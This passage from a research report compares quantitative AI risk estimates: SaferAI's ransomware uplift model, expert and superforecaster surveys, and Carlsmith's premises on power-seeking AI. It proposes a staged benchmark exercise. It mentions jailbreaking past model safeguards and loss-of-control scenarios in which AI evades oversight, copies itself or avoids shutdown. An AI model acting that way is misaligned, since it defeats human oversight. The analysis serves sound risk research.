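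Small increases in the inputs produce a large increase when multiplied together. Repeating the baseline calculation with the new most likely values gives about $260 million a year at the October 2025 level and $590 million for the hypothetical AI model, or 2.5 and nearly 6 times the baseline. But the simulated distributions peak at $103 million and $196 million. The peak of a skewed distribution can be far below the product of its inputs' most likely values, so comparing the $102 million baseline with the $103 million peak would wrongly suggest that the AI of 2025 added almost nothing. The simulated ranges are also very wide. At the October 2025 level, the 5th percentile is $9 million and the 95th is $1.7 billion.

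The paper measures uplift as the mean risk with AI divided by the mean baseline risk. By that measure, the AI of October 2025 increased risk in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in phishing. No single parameter drove the increases. Risk fell in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms. The explanation generated by the language models was that AI tools could hinder or mislead skilled attackers. But part of the fall looks like an artefact, because the language models' ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges, and cutting off a long upper tail lowers the mean even if nobody believes that attackers have become less effective.

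The phishing scenario has the largest uplift, but this result also needs caution. It relies on scores from two capability benchmarks, and neither tests social engineering, the skill of deceiving people. In scenario 5, the human experts estimated much larger increases than the language models did.

### Where a second team could reasonably differ

The researchers give their sources for scenario 5, so readers can see how far other defensible choices would shift the baseline. Each alternative in the table below changes one choice and uses only figures from the paper.

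| Parameter | SaferAI's value | Alternative | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that both encrypt and steal data | 40%, leaving 10 groups | About 90%, leaving 21 groups | $215 million |
| Attempts per group | 200 | 35, if past successes are per group | $18 million |
| Attempts per group | 200 | 550, if past successes are per person and 6.4% of attempts succeed | $280 million |
| Recovery cost | $0.65 million | $1.5 million, from the previous year's survey | $213 million |
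| Chance of success | 6.4% | 8.4%, if encryption without theft counts | $134 million |

The two alternative values for the number of attempts come from the calculation based on past successes. The researchers divided three to four successes per person per year by an assumed success rate of 10%, then multiplied by ten people to get about 350 attempts. Using the model's own success rate of 6.4% would give about 550.

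Some of the success counts are also per affiliate, which the paper elsewhere defines as a whole group. If these counts describe groups, the answer drops to 35. But court records of two convicted men, who each carried out at least four to six attacks a year, support the per-person reading.

If one team chose 35 attempts and another chose 21 groups, 550 attempts and the higher recovery cost, their estimates would be $18 million and about $1.2 billion. The estimates would differ by a factor of nearly 70 even though neither team had changed the structure of the model or considered AI.

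Real data can narrow this gap. The researchers scaled up their ransom income estimate to all affiliates and got about $600 million a year, close to the $813 million that the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis reported for global ransom payments in 2024. Scaling up the low estimate gives about $110 million, and the high one gives $1.7 billion. Both look doubtful, especially the low one. This check is limited because it assumes that all affiliates earn about the same per person and covers only ransoms, while recovery costs make up about 80% of the harm. Even so, few other AI risk estimates can be compared with any outside figure.

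Teams could also disagree about how capable an AI model is even when they have the same test results. In the paper, the best BountyBench result came from OpenAI's o3 model, which solved the 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st of 47 tasks ranked from easiest to hardest. The simulation needs a single capability level, so the researchers added up these ranks to get 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105, and including the 15th would bring the total to 120, so they treated o3 as able to solve those 14 tasks and nothing harder.

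For Cybench, they worked from the number of tasks solved. The same method would have put o3 at level 5 on BountyBench. The paper also gives two different ranks, 13th and 16th, for the task it used to represent o3 in the human experts' estimates. If 16th is correct, their rule should have selected the task ranked 3rd. DIGMAP's participants found mistakes like this by comparing their models in detail, and participants in an AI exercise probably would too.

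The researchers also chose a structure in which attackers have unrestricted access to the AI model and defenders don't adapt. A team that thought only half of attackers could get around a company's safeguards would report a smaller uplift. The researchers left safeguards out because even leading models were still easy enough to jailbreak (manipulate into ignoring their safeguards). That is reasonable when modelling a determined gang, but it makes the estimate less useful to a company deciding whether its safeguards are good enough.

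Finally, the researchers worry that experts who review a finished baseline may be drawn towards its numbers. They suggest that future work could have many experts build their own risk models and then reach a consensus. This would resemble the free stage of a benchmark exercise, although they want the experts to agree, not to measure how much they disagree.

### The other candidates

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for assessing an AI system's risks to society as a whole. Assessors go through the system's capabilities, knowledge and access to tools, trace how each could lead to harm, and place the likelihood and severity of that harm in bands. A public workbook combines the results into a report card. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that precise probabilities make little sense for rare or unprecedented events, so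 their bands span orders of magnitude.

Murray and colleagues say the framework can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. That could help an organiser who wanted to learn which hazards different teams notice, as in the hazard identification stage of ASSURANCE. The bands are a bigger problem because they distort the spread of estimates. With a boundary at 10%, teams that estimate 9% and 11% land in different bands, while teams that estimate 1.1% and 9% land in the same one. Organisers would need to collect the numbers behind the bands.

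For biological attacks, Murray and colleagues point to two sets of 2025 estimates, one by Righetti and one by Halstead and Righetti. They start from a hypothetical result, such as AI raising by 10 percentage points the share of science undergraduates who can synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and estimate how much this would increase the chance of an event such as an epidemic started by a lone terrorist. This format would suit an exercise because every team could start from the same result. Teams would still have to decide how many people would attempt an attack, whether they resemble the students, and how often a synthesised virus would lead to an epidemic.

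The lack of recent attacks would set an upper limit but would not settle much of this. For example, thirty years without an attack would make a yearly chance much above 10% unlikely, but would be compatible with both 5% and 1 in 100,000, which differ by a factor of 5,000. Organisers would also have to restrict who could see a detailed brief, because it might help an attacker.

Loss of control is the hardest case to specify. SaferAI's method starts from a baseline without AI, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that loss of control has no such baseline. Teams would also need to replace "attempts per year", perhaps with the number of AI systems running with certain permissions or the number of opportunities each has to evade oversight. These choices alone could change an estimate by orders of magnitude.

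A deeper difficulty, according to Wisakanto and colleagues, is that AI systems can fail in ways their designers did not anticipate, and standard event sequences do not capture these failures. Existing models are also sparse. Murray and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Chin that maps pathways to loss of control but does not quantify them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI estimates the risk with a short chain of conditional probabilities, and reviewers supplied their own probabilities for the same chain.

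| Candidate | Published structure | Evidence for parameters | Could another team rerun it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's scenario 5 | Full baseline, with values and reasons | Industry surveys, government and court records, nine experts | Baseline: yes, by hand. Uplift: only with the rationales, prompts and code that the researchers promised to release |
| SaferAI's other eight scenarios | Short summaries | Similar records, and language models for uplift | Not from the summaries alone |
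| Wisakanto and colleagues' framework | General method and workbook | Test results and assessors' judgement | The procedure, but each team would supply its own scenarios and bands |
| Biological attack | A chain from a study result to an epidemic | Hypothetical study results and the lack of recent attacks | Only with every step and the source of each number |
| Loss of control | Qualitative pathways or short chains | Mostly judgement | The arithmetic, but not the reasoning behind the inputs |

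### Which should come first?

Ransomware against small and medium-sized firms is the best choice for a first exercise. An organiser could show where a team departed from a published analysis and use ransom payments as a rough check for implausible answers. All teams could report harm in dollars, and the brief would need to contain little that criminals don't already know. The organiser would have to update the AI side, since the October 2025 scores are now a year old and the method only works if the strongest AI models still fail some of the tasks. Teams could also read SaferAI's $102 million figure beforehand and adjust their estimates towards it, so it might be worth changing the target or the country.

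The main objection is that ransomware costing $102 million a year is not a catastrophe. Rare disasters have less data and more extreme outcomes, so teams would probably disagree more about them. If their ransomware estimates were close, that would be weak evidence that their estimates for a pandemic or a loss of control would be close too. But if teams can't agree on attacks that happen every week, there is little reason to trust any single team's estimate of something that has never happened.

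Scenario 8, the attack that cuts power to a million people, would make a good second case. It is closer to a catastrophe, and it has precedents in attacks on electricity networks, including one in Ukraine in 2022. But the paper only summarises this scenario, so the organiser would first need to describe the electricity company and its defences in much more detail.

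## How far do existing estimates of AI catastrophe diverge?

Researchers have often asked many people the same question about AI risk, and the answers give a first idea of how much teams' estimates might differ. The answers differ by anything from less than a factor of two to a factor of several million, depending largely on how precisely the researchers defined the event, the period and the steps leading up to it.

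### 272 experts and 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions separately, see the group's answers and may then revise their own.

The researchers ran three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that the risk might cause in the five years to late 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

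On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm if organisations and governments added no new AI safeguards. The highest estimate was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to deceive people or help design weapons, followed by 21% for weapons and cyberattacks and 18% for concentration of power. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, the average estimates stayed above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

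Saeri and colleagues say that the experts behind these averages disagreed sharply on how likely catastrophic outcomes are. The 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes the uncertainty in the average, not the spread of individual answers. With 34 to 163 raters, an interval of that width implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of very roughly 14 to 31 percentage points. Some experts probably answered close to zero and others far above the 21.5% average.

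The study's headline figures are also means, while most other studies of this kind report medians. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 90%, the mean is about 10% and the median is 1%.

The experts may not have been estimating the same event. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts could have focused on different kinds of harm and imagined different routes to the threshold. Losses of $100 billion are much easier to reach than a million deaths. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* cites an estimate that cybercrime already does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, so an expert thinking about money might count a moderate worsening of hacking and fraud as a catastrophe, while one thinking about deaths would need something closer to a pandemic or a war. The description of the safeguards was also deliberately brief, and experts may have imagined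 quite different policies.

Nobody can combine the 24 figures into one overall risk, because the researchers did not ask how much the catastrophes overlap. With 18 risks at 10% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent and 10% if they always happened together.

The panel may also have been more worried than AI experts in general. Some members nominated themselves, and only 20% of the 826 people the researchers invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey.

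### Estimates of a human-caused epidemic

A narrower question removes some of this ambiguity. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts). Participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI reached certain abilities.

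The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3%, which rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. The median was 1.25% in a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. It fell to 0.4% when the experts also assumed protection against jailbreaks and a legal duty on companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

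Medians don't show how far individuals disagreed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues also report quartiles for a similar question, which they put to 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their definition also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, with a lower quartile of 0.005% and an upper quartile of 1%. The middle half of the answers therefore spanned a factor of 200. The median was 60 times the lower quartile, but the upper quartile was only about three times the median, so people disagreed most about how close to zero the risk is.

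The two panels gave the same median even though their members disagreed widely. A company that consulted a single forecaster could easily have received an estimate of 0.005% or 1%. The matching medians are also weaker evidence than they look, because members of the second panel could have read the first panel's published answer.

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to predict the result of a randomised trial of whether language models helped novices with laboratory work. The 15 who predicted it most accurately still disagreed about the chance of an outbreak. Their lower and upper quartiles were 0.01% and 0.725%, which differ by a factor of about 70. People who broadly agree about how much AI helps in the laboratory can evidently disagree about other steps towards an outbreak, such as how many people would try to cause one and whether a pathogen would spread.

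Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned that the trial had found no significant benefit from the language models, and saw each other's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, but the middle half of the answers covered a much narrower range. The forecasters received the trial result and each other's forecasts together, so it's unclear whether the evidence persuaded them or they moved towards the group.

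### Sceptical and concerned forecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which subject experts and superforecasters estimated the risks from several threats to humanity and still disagreed after long discussion. Saeri and colleagues cite it for a roughly 3% chance that AI causes human extinction this century, but they don't separate the two groups' estimates. For a catastrophe by 2030, they cite a range of 0.01% to 0.35% from forecasting tournaments. This is far below their own panel's estimates, but the tournament counted only events with around 800 million deaths or more as catastrophes.

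The tournament was supposed to make the two groups argue, but in a comment on Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023), one participant wrote that "barely any arguing happened" in their subgroup.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later, smaller project by the Forecasting Research Institute that involved much more discussion. In April and May 2023, 11 sceptical and 11 concerned participants exchanged arguments for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. At the start, the sceptics gave a median chance of 0.10% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or something comparably final) by 2100, and the concerned group gave 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%, which narrowed the gap from a factor of 250 to a factor of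 about 170.

The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so this gap does not measure how much forecasters usually differ. The project is more useful for narrowing down the causes of the disagreement. Misunderstanding is an unlikely cause, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups also gave similar estimates for a parameter that might seem decisive, the chance that AI will outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The sceptics put it at 90% and the concerned group at 88%.

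Participants then looked for short-term questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find, by 2030, that an AI system had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

Changing the outcome and the time period made far more difference. When the question covered the next thousand years and included severe harms short of extinction, the sceptics put the probability at 30% and the concerned group put it at 40%. The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether AI will go badly was therefore about timing and about which outcomes count as bad.

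The institute also noticed that the concerned group trusted theoretical arguments with several logical steps more than the sceptics did. If that is right, giving both groups the same risk model might not bring their estimates closer together, because some sceptics would doubt the model itself.

### Carlsmith's six premises

One set of AI estimates resembles the stage of a benchmark exercise in which every team receives the same model, although nobody planned it that way. Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe from six premises, each assuming that the earlier ones are true. His employer, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, commissioned reviews of the report. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) collects the results.

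The premises concern the period up to 2070:

1. **Timelines.** People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how to gain power.
2. **Incentives.** There are strong reasons to build and use such systems.
3. **Alignment difficulty.** It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
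4. **High-impact failures.** Some of these systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. **Disempowerment.** The problem grows until practically all humans permanently lose power.
6. **Catastrophe.** That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe.

Twelve reviewers gave an overall probability that Carlsmith could publish. Their answers cover almost the whole range between impossible and probable.

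| Reviewer | Overall probability by 2070 | Premise with the lowest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | Alignment difficulty, 0.1% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | Under 0.001% | Catastrophe, far below 0.1% |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | Alignment difficulty, 15% |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | Disempowerment, 20% |
| Wallace | 2% | Timelines, 10% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 2% | High-impact failures, 10% |
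| Tarsney | 3.5% | High-impact failures, 40% |
| Nanda | 9% | Incentives, 50% |
| Levinstein | 12% | Disempowerment, 50% |
| Lifland | 30% | Timelines, 65% |
| Kokotajlo | 65% | Alignment difficulty, 75% |
| Soares | Over 77% | Did not use all six premises |

The highest estimate is more than three million times the lowest. Without the two reviewers who gave the lowest estimates, one of whom may have misread the final premise, the ratio is about 190, which is still very large for people who were all working from the same argument. Carlsmith's own estimate was 5%, and *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of his report, says that he raised it to more than 10% a year later.

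Because the model multiplies the probabilities of six premises, each premise's share of the disagreement can be calculated. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and each share is based on how closely the logarithm for that premise varies with the total across reviewers. The table below shows the shares for eight of the nine reviewers who gave a figure for every premise. It leaves out Thorstad, whose extreme answers would dominate the result. The shares are calculated here from the published answers and do not appear in Carlsmith's work.

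| Premise | Carlsmith | Range of the eight reviewers | Share of their disagreement | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 25–90% | 20% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 50–90% | 2% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 15–80% | 25% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 10–90% | 17% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 20–95% | 25% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 50–98% | 11% | 40% |

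No single premise explains most of the disagreement. The two largest contributors, alignment difficulty and disempowerment, together explain half of it, and the incentives premise explains very little. Adding Thorstad's answers raises the combined share of the largest two to 84%, because he gave them probabilities of 0.1% and 0.5%. Eight people are too few for the exact percentages to mean much.

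People with opposite views can also reach similar totals. Wallace and the anonymous software engineer both arrived at 2%. Wallace thought the technology was 10% likely to exist by 2070 and 95% likely to fail badly if it did. The engineer thought it was 90% likely to exist but only 10% likely to fail badly.

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later collected reviews from 21 superforecasters, whose combined answers are in the last column. Their overall estimate was 1%. They were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, and the product of their answers to those is about twice his. The product of their answers to the last three is about one-fiftieth of his. Carlsmith argues that the sixth premise is largely a matter of ethics, so better forecasting would not settle it.

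The superforecasters gave an overall estimate of 1%, but their answers to the premises multiply to about 0.2%. Kokotajlo gave 65% overall, but his six answers multiply to 44%. One possible reason for such gaps is the multi-stage fallacy, in which splitting an event into many steps tends to make its estimated probability too low. People may forget to assume that the earlier steps have already happened, or hesitate to give any step a very high probability.

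But the superforecasters' figures are medians, and the product of medians can differ from the median of the products. Suppose three people assign two premises probabilities of 10% and 10%, 10% and 90%, and 90% and 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, which gives a product of 1%, but the median of the three people's own products is 9%. The superforecasters' gap could come from this effect without anyone reasoning badly.

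Carlsmith accepts that the fallacy is a concern. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he replied that avoiding steps is also risky, because people may not notice how many things have to go wrong for the conclusion to hold. He added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises.

Even with agreed premises, the definitions made the forecasts harder to interpret. One superforecaster gave two forecasts, based on two readings of "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith averaged them. The group gave an 80% chance of his category of advanced planning systems by 2070 but a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by the same date. Carlsmith questions whether the difference between the two definitions justifies such a large gap.

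### Human experts and simulated ones

SaferAI's cyber study also held the model fixed. The nine human experts on its small-firm ransomware scenario gave estimates in two rounds, with a discussion between them. The simulated experts were five invented characters, all played by the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the simulated experts' estimates of the chance that an attack step succeeds were within 6% of the human experts' estimates on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the harm per attack, were up to 70% lower. Because the estimates are multiplied to get total risk, putting two quantities 70% lower and agreeing on everything else would make the total about 11 times lower. For some levels of AI ability, the simulated and human estimates of the increase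 in total risk differed by more than a factor of ten.

The human experts also disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as they imagined more capable AI. The researchers point out that this may be partly because probabilities cannot exceed 100%. A step that already succeeds 60% of the time can improve by a factor of at most 1.7, while the number of attackers has no such limit. Someone comparing estimates could therefore see close probabilities and overestimate how much the experts agree.

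The width of an expert's uncertainty range was not a reliable guide to how far their best guess was from the group average. The correlation between the two varied from 0.08 to 0.8 depending on the expert, so some experts were far from their colleagues without being noticeably less sure. This does not prove that they were wrong, because the rest of the group could have been.

Some answers looked like lapses. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline without AI, possibly because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimates for every level of AI ability.

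The simulated experts varied less than the human ones, and the researchers suspect that the five characters were too similar. One language model played all five, so they were not independent sources. The same would apply to teams in a benchmark exercise if they used the same AI model to fill in their parameters.

The researchers also calculated, for all nine scenarios, how much the distribution of total risk would change if they knew one factor exactly. The number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and harm per attack contributed roughly equally to the uncertainty. This result isn't directly comparable with the human experts' larger disagreement about quantities, because the calculation includes the range that each estimator gave, and the estimators were simulated for eight of the nine scenarios.

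### Should experts estimate the total directly?

All these chains of steps assume that people estimate small pieces better than they estimate the whole. A critic in an online discussion of SaferAI's cyber models doubted this, and suggested instead describing a new AI model's abilities to cybersecurity experts in detail and asking them to estimate the median annual damage directly.

The critic mainly argues that the chain leaves out effects that could completely change the answer. If AI made attacks more profitable, many more criminals might start attacking. Defenders losing large sums would improve their security and could use AI to find flaws in their own software. Governments might also intervene. An expert asked to estimate the total can account for all of this, even if only roughly.

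Expected harm in the ransomware baseline could depend substantially on how gangs and defenders respond to a higher success rate. Doubling the success rate alone would raise expected harm from about $102 million to $204 million. If the higher profits also doubled the number of gangs, it would reach $408 million, and if defenders then halved the success rate, it would return to $204 million. An expert could allow for these responses when estimating the number of gangs, but the model does not ensure that the separate estimates are consistent.

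SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier to reason about, and cited older studies in which breaking a question down improved the estimates. They conceded that these studies may not apply to AI and that multiplying the component estimates could cancel any gain in accuracy. Their stronger argument was that a company can't tell from a single total which defence to strengthen, nor can two experts see where they disagree.

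The researchers also worried that experts who estimate only the total would each imagine a different attack. Experts had interpreted even the narrow questions differently. The researchers argued that once everyone uses the same structure, the remaining spread in estimates is more likely to reflect real disagreement about the numbers.

The critic also objected that if experts agree on every narrow question but still disagree about the total, they must disagree about the structure, and the organiser's chosen model would hide that disagreement. SaferAI's researchers partly accepted this. They said that letting experts interpret the scenario for themselves might average over many assumptions, as a crowd's forecasts do, and that they had no good argument against this idea but had not tested it.

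The nuclear exercises support both sides. The free stage of the human-factors exercise showed that answers are hard to compare when each team has a different event in mind. DIGMAP showed that an assumption shared by every model can matter more than the differences between the models. A common structure makes answers easier to compare, but the spread of those answers doesn't reflect uncertainty about the structure itself.

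The obvious test is to ask the same people for both a direct estimate and one built up step by step. SaferAI's researchers want to do this and use the direct answers to check their model, but they have lacked the time and the money to pay experts. The superforecasters and Kokotajlo gave higher totals directly than through Carlsmith's premises. This fits the worry that long chains of premises make estimates too low, but it doesn't show which figures were better. Most of the other reviewers' totals equal the product of the probabilities they gave to the premises.

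### Why individual disagreement is a poor guide to teams

None of these studies compares risk models that people built independently. In the Delphi study and the biological surveys, participants didn't make their models explicit. The researchers could collect written reasons, but they couldn't replace one expert's assumption about the number of attackers with another's and recalculate, so they couldn't separate the causes of disagreement. Carlsmith's reviews and SaferAI's study used explicit models, but a single author or group designed each one, so the spread in their estimates doesn't include disagreement about which model to use.

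The second kind misses disagreements about the structure of the argument, which several of Carlsmith's reviewers raised. Soares thought the argument should be turned around, so that survival was the outcome requiring many things to go right. Lifland wanted to start from what a good outcome would require. Nanda wanted a separate premise for warning shots, smaller disasters that might alert people in time. Any of these could have become a rival model for the other reviewers to fill in, but the reviewers mostly expressed their objections as comments or adjusted probabilities.

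The surveys may also overstate how much teams would differ, because a team combines several people's views and has time to check sources, while a survey participant may spend a few minutes on each number. Among the eight reviewers in the calculation above, the base-10 logarithm of the product had a standard deviation of about 0.75, so a typical reviewer was a factor of five or six from the middle. If teams of four such people averaged their logarithms and the members' estimates were independent, the standard deviation between teams would fall to about 0.38, or a factor of 2.4.

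But colleagues are rarely independent. They often share training, an employer and a general view of how dangerous AI is, and averaging cannot remove a bias the whole team holds. Teams would also have to choose their own scenarios and structures, which the reviewers mostly did not have to do, and those choices could add more disagreement than averaging removes.

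## How would a staged exercise on one AI threat model run?

This hypothetical protocol combines features of the nuclear and chemical exercises, a similar exercise on hydrogen safety, and SaferAI's method for modelling cyberattacks. Figures in examples without a cited source are invented.

The example in this section is ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, specifically manufacturers with 75 to 250 employees in Germany, France and the Netherlands, a group that SaferAI has not analysed separately. The teams estimate how much harm ransomware would do to these firms in 2027 if criminals could use a particular AI model, called Model X here, and how much if they couldn't. They make these estimates five times, and before each repeat the organisers fix one more part of the analysis for all teams.

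### What do the organisers fix first?

| Choice | Setting in the running case |
|---|---|
| AI model | One released version of Model X, with a list of the tools it can use and a limit on what attackers spend running it |
| Comparison | The same year, with attackers limited to AI models released before Model X |
| Safeguards | Attackers have unrestricted access, and teams separately estimate how many would get it in practice |
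| Period | Calendar year 2027 |
| Population at risk | All manufacturers of this size in the three countries, with a count of the firms and a description of their defences |
| Harm | The victims' recovery costs, lost sales and ransom payments, in 2026 dollars |

The organisers say only that the attackers are criminals who want money. They leave the teams to decide how skilled the attackers are, how many there are and how they work, because these choices may cause much of the disagreement between teams.

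*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* draws most of its baseline statistics from the period before criminals widely used AI. Newer incident data will include AI-assisted attacks. A team that treats this newer data as if it described a world without AI, and then adds uplift, counts part of the uplift twice. Comparing Model X with earlier AI models avoids this problem and is closer to the decision a developer faces before a release.

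SaferAI's researchers assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the model, but suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past its safeguards. The exercise should collect this factor separately. Suppose two teams agree that unrestricted access would add $100 million of harm, but one thinks 90% of attackers would get past the safeguards and the other thinks 10% would. They would report uplifts of $90 million and $10 million, even though they disagree only about the safeguards. The factor should multiply only the added harm, since criminals who can't use Model X will still attack firms without it.

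The brief also has to say how well the firms defend themselves, because teams told only "average defences" would each picture a different firm. SaferAI's researchers describe their targets with an existing scale, the Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model, and assume at least level 1 in every area and level 2 in some.

Even ordinary words like "attempt" need definitions. SaferAI's researchers found a count of 493 million ransomware attempts worldwide in 2022. They assumed roughly 3,000 people were carrying out attacks, which would mean about 160,000 attempts each. The count therefore probably includes every phishing email or every scan for weak systems. Their own model counts an attempt only when attackers try to exploit a flaw in a particular firm's system, and the exercise could use the same definition.

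Teams will misread even a good brief. *Benchmark Exercise on Risk Assessment Methods*, by Ham, Marangon and colleagues, describes how nine organisations from seven countries assessed a fictitious hydrogen refuelling station. Some got the length of the compressor room wrong and so used a volume of 63 cubic metres instead of 67.5. When the teams calculated how far away an explosion would be dangerous, some measured from the leak and others from the point where the drifting gas caught fire.

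A short test before the first phase would catch some of these errors. Each team would answer factual questions about the brief, such as whether a firm counts as a victim if thieves copy its files but encrypt nothing. The organisers would correct wrong answers without discussing the risk. Boring and colleagues describe a similar step in research on computer models of human behaviour, where researchers check that every model works as intended before comparing any predictions.

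### What goes into the evidence pack?

The evidence pack contains evidence about the AI model and evidence about ransomware incidents, and the organisers should release them at different times.

Every team receives the AI evidence on the first day. If teams tested Model X themselves, the organisers couldn't separate differences in testing from differences in risk modelling. The drawback is that the exercise won't show how much a risk estimate depends on who tested the model.

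*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes three main sources of this evidence. Automated tests are easy to repeat but poor at imitating the back-and-forth of real misuse. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the AI model. In uplift trials, researchers compare people who have the AI model with people who don't. Each method involves different assumptions about the attacker, and testers often disclose too little for outsiders to compare results. For every test, the pack should therefore state who played the attacker, what tools and how much time they had, how many tries they got and which tasks they completed. A percentage alone isn't enough, because two AI models can both solve 12% of the tasks while one solves much harder ones.

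The tests should also match the ways criminals get in. Many attackers start with a phishing email, but neither of the two capability benchmarks SaferAI used covers phishing. The appendix of *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) lists alternatives, including CyberSecEval 3, which covers automated social engineering.

The organisers hold back the incident evidence until the fourth phase. It would include victim surveys, police and court records, and reports from security firms. Teams disagree partly because they choose different sources, and handing out the evidence early would hide that disagreement. In the hydrogen exercise, partners chose their own figures for the chance that leaking hydrogen would not catch fire, and Ham and colleagues report values from 0% to 85%.

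Organisers should leave genuine conflicts in the incident evidence and correct only clear mistakes. If the evidence contained one good figure for each parameter, teams wouldn't need to use the judgement that the fourth phase is meant to measure. Correcting mistakes also takes care. SaferAI's notes give an average ransom payout of $330,000 for firms with revenue of $10–50 million and an average demand of $109,000. Victims rarely pay three times what criminals ask for, so someone may have swapped the two figures, and an organiser would need to check the original survey.

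### The five phases

| Phase | Teams receive | Teams submit | What the organisers have just fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Free analysis | The brief and the AI evidence | Their scenarios, risk model, parameters and totals | Nothing beyond the brief |
| 2. Common scenarios | One list of scenarios | An estimate for each scenario, from their own risk model | Which attacks to count |
| 3. Common structure | A risk model with the numbers left blank | A value and a range for each parameter | How to model each attack |
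| 4. Common evidence | The incident evidence, and an instruction to use nothing else | New values, with the passage behind each one | Which sources to use |
| 5. Common values | One value and range for each parameter | The calculated total | How to turn evidence into numbers |

The organisers measure the spread of the teams' estimates after each phase, as in the nuclear exercises. If the spread drops, whatever they have just fixed was probably a source of disagreement.

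In the free phase, organisers should ask for very few compulsory results. The hydrogen exercise prescribed outputs for its free phase, but some partners lacked the tools, expertise, time or money to produce them. Only two completed a full risk calculation, and Ham and colleagues often had only two figures to compare. For the ransomware case, three results would be enough: total harm, the number of successful attacks and the average harm per success, each with and without Model X. Almost any method can produce these, and organisers should check that each team can do so before recruiting it.

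For phase 2, the organisers merge the teams' scenarios into one list. In the running case, it might include attackers who exploit unpatched software, buy stolen passwords, send phishing emails or break in through an IT supplier that serves many firms. These categories overlap because phishing is one way to steal a password. The list therefore needs a rule such as "classify each attack by how the criminals first got in". Teams can add scenarios they think are missing, but they report these separately so that the organisers can compare totals with and without them.

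This phase could change the estimate substantially. SaferAI's model counts only the roughly 10 groups that break in through software flaws. A team that included groups using any method of entry would count 32, and with the other numbers unchanged, expected harm would rise from $102 million to about $330 million.

In phase 3, the organisers hand out a structure that names and defines every parameter and shows how the parameters combine, but contains no numbers. If it followed SaferAI's model, teams would estimate the number of groups, the attempts per group, nine attack steps and the harm per success. Each team would estimate these 12 parameters with and without Model X, giving 24 estimates, about half of the 50 that each of SaferAI's experts had to give.

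Reasonable teams would build this structure differently. SaferAI's researchers left out persistence, the step in which attackers secure a way back into a system, because fast attackers can manage without it. But one of their sources found persistence in 82% of the ransomware attacks it observed in 2022. A team that added it as a required step with an 80% chance of success would cut its total by a fifth. Organisers have to choose one version. They should explain their choice and not default to a participating team's method.

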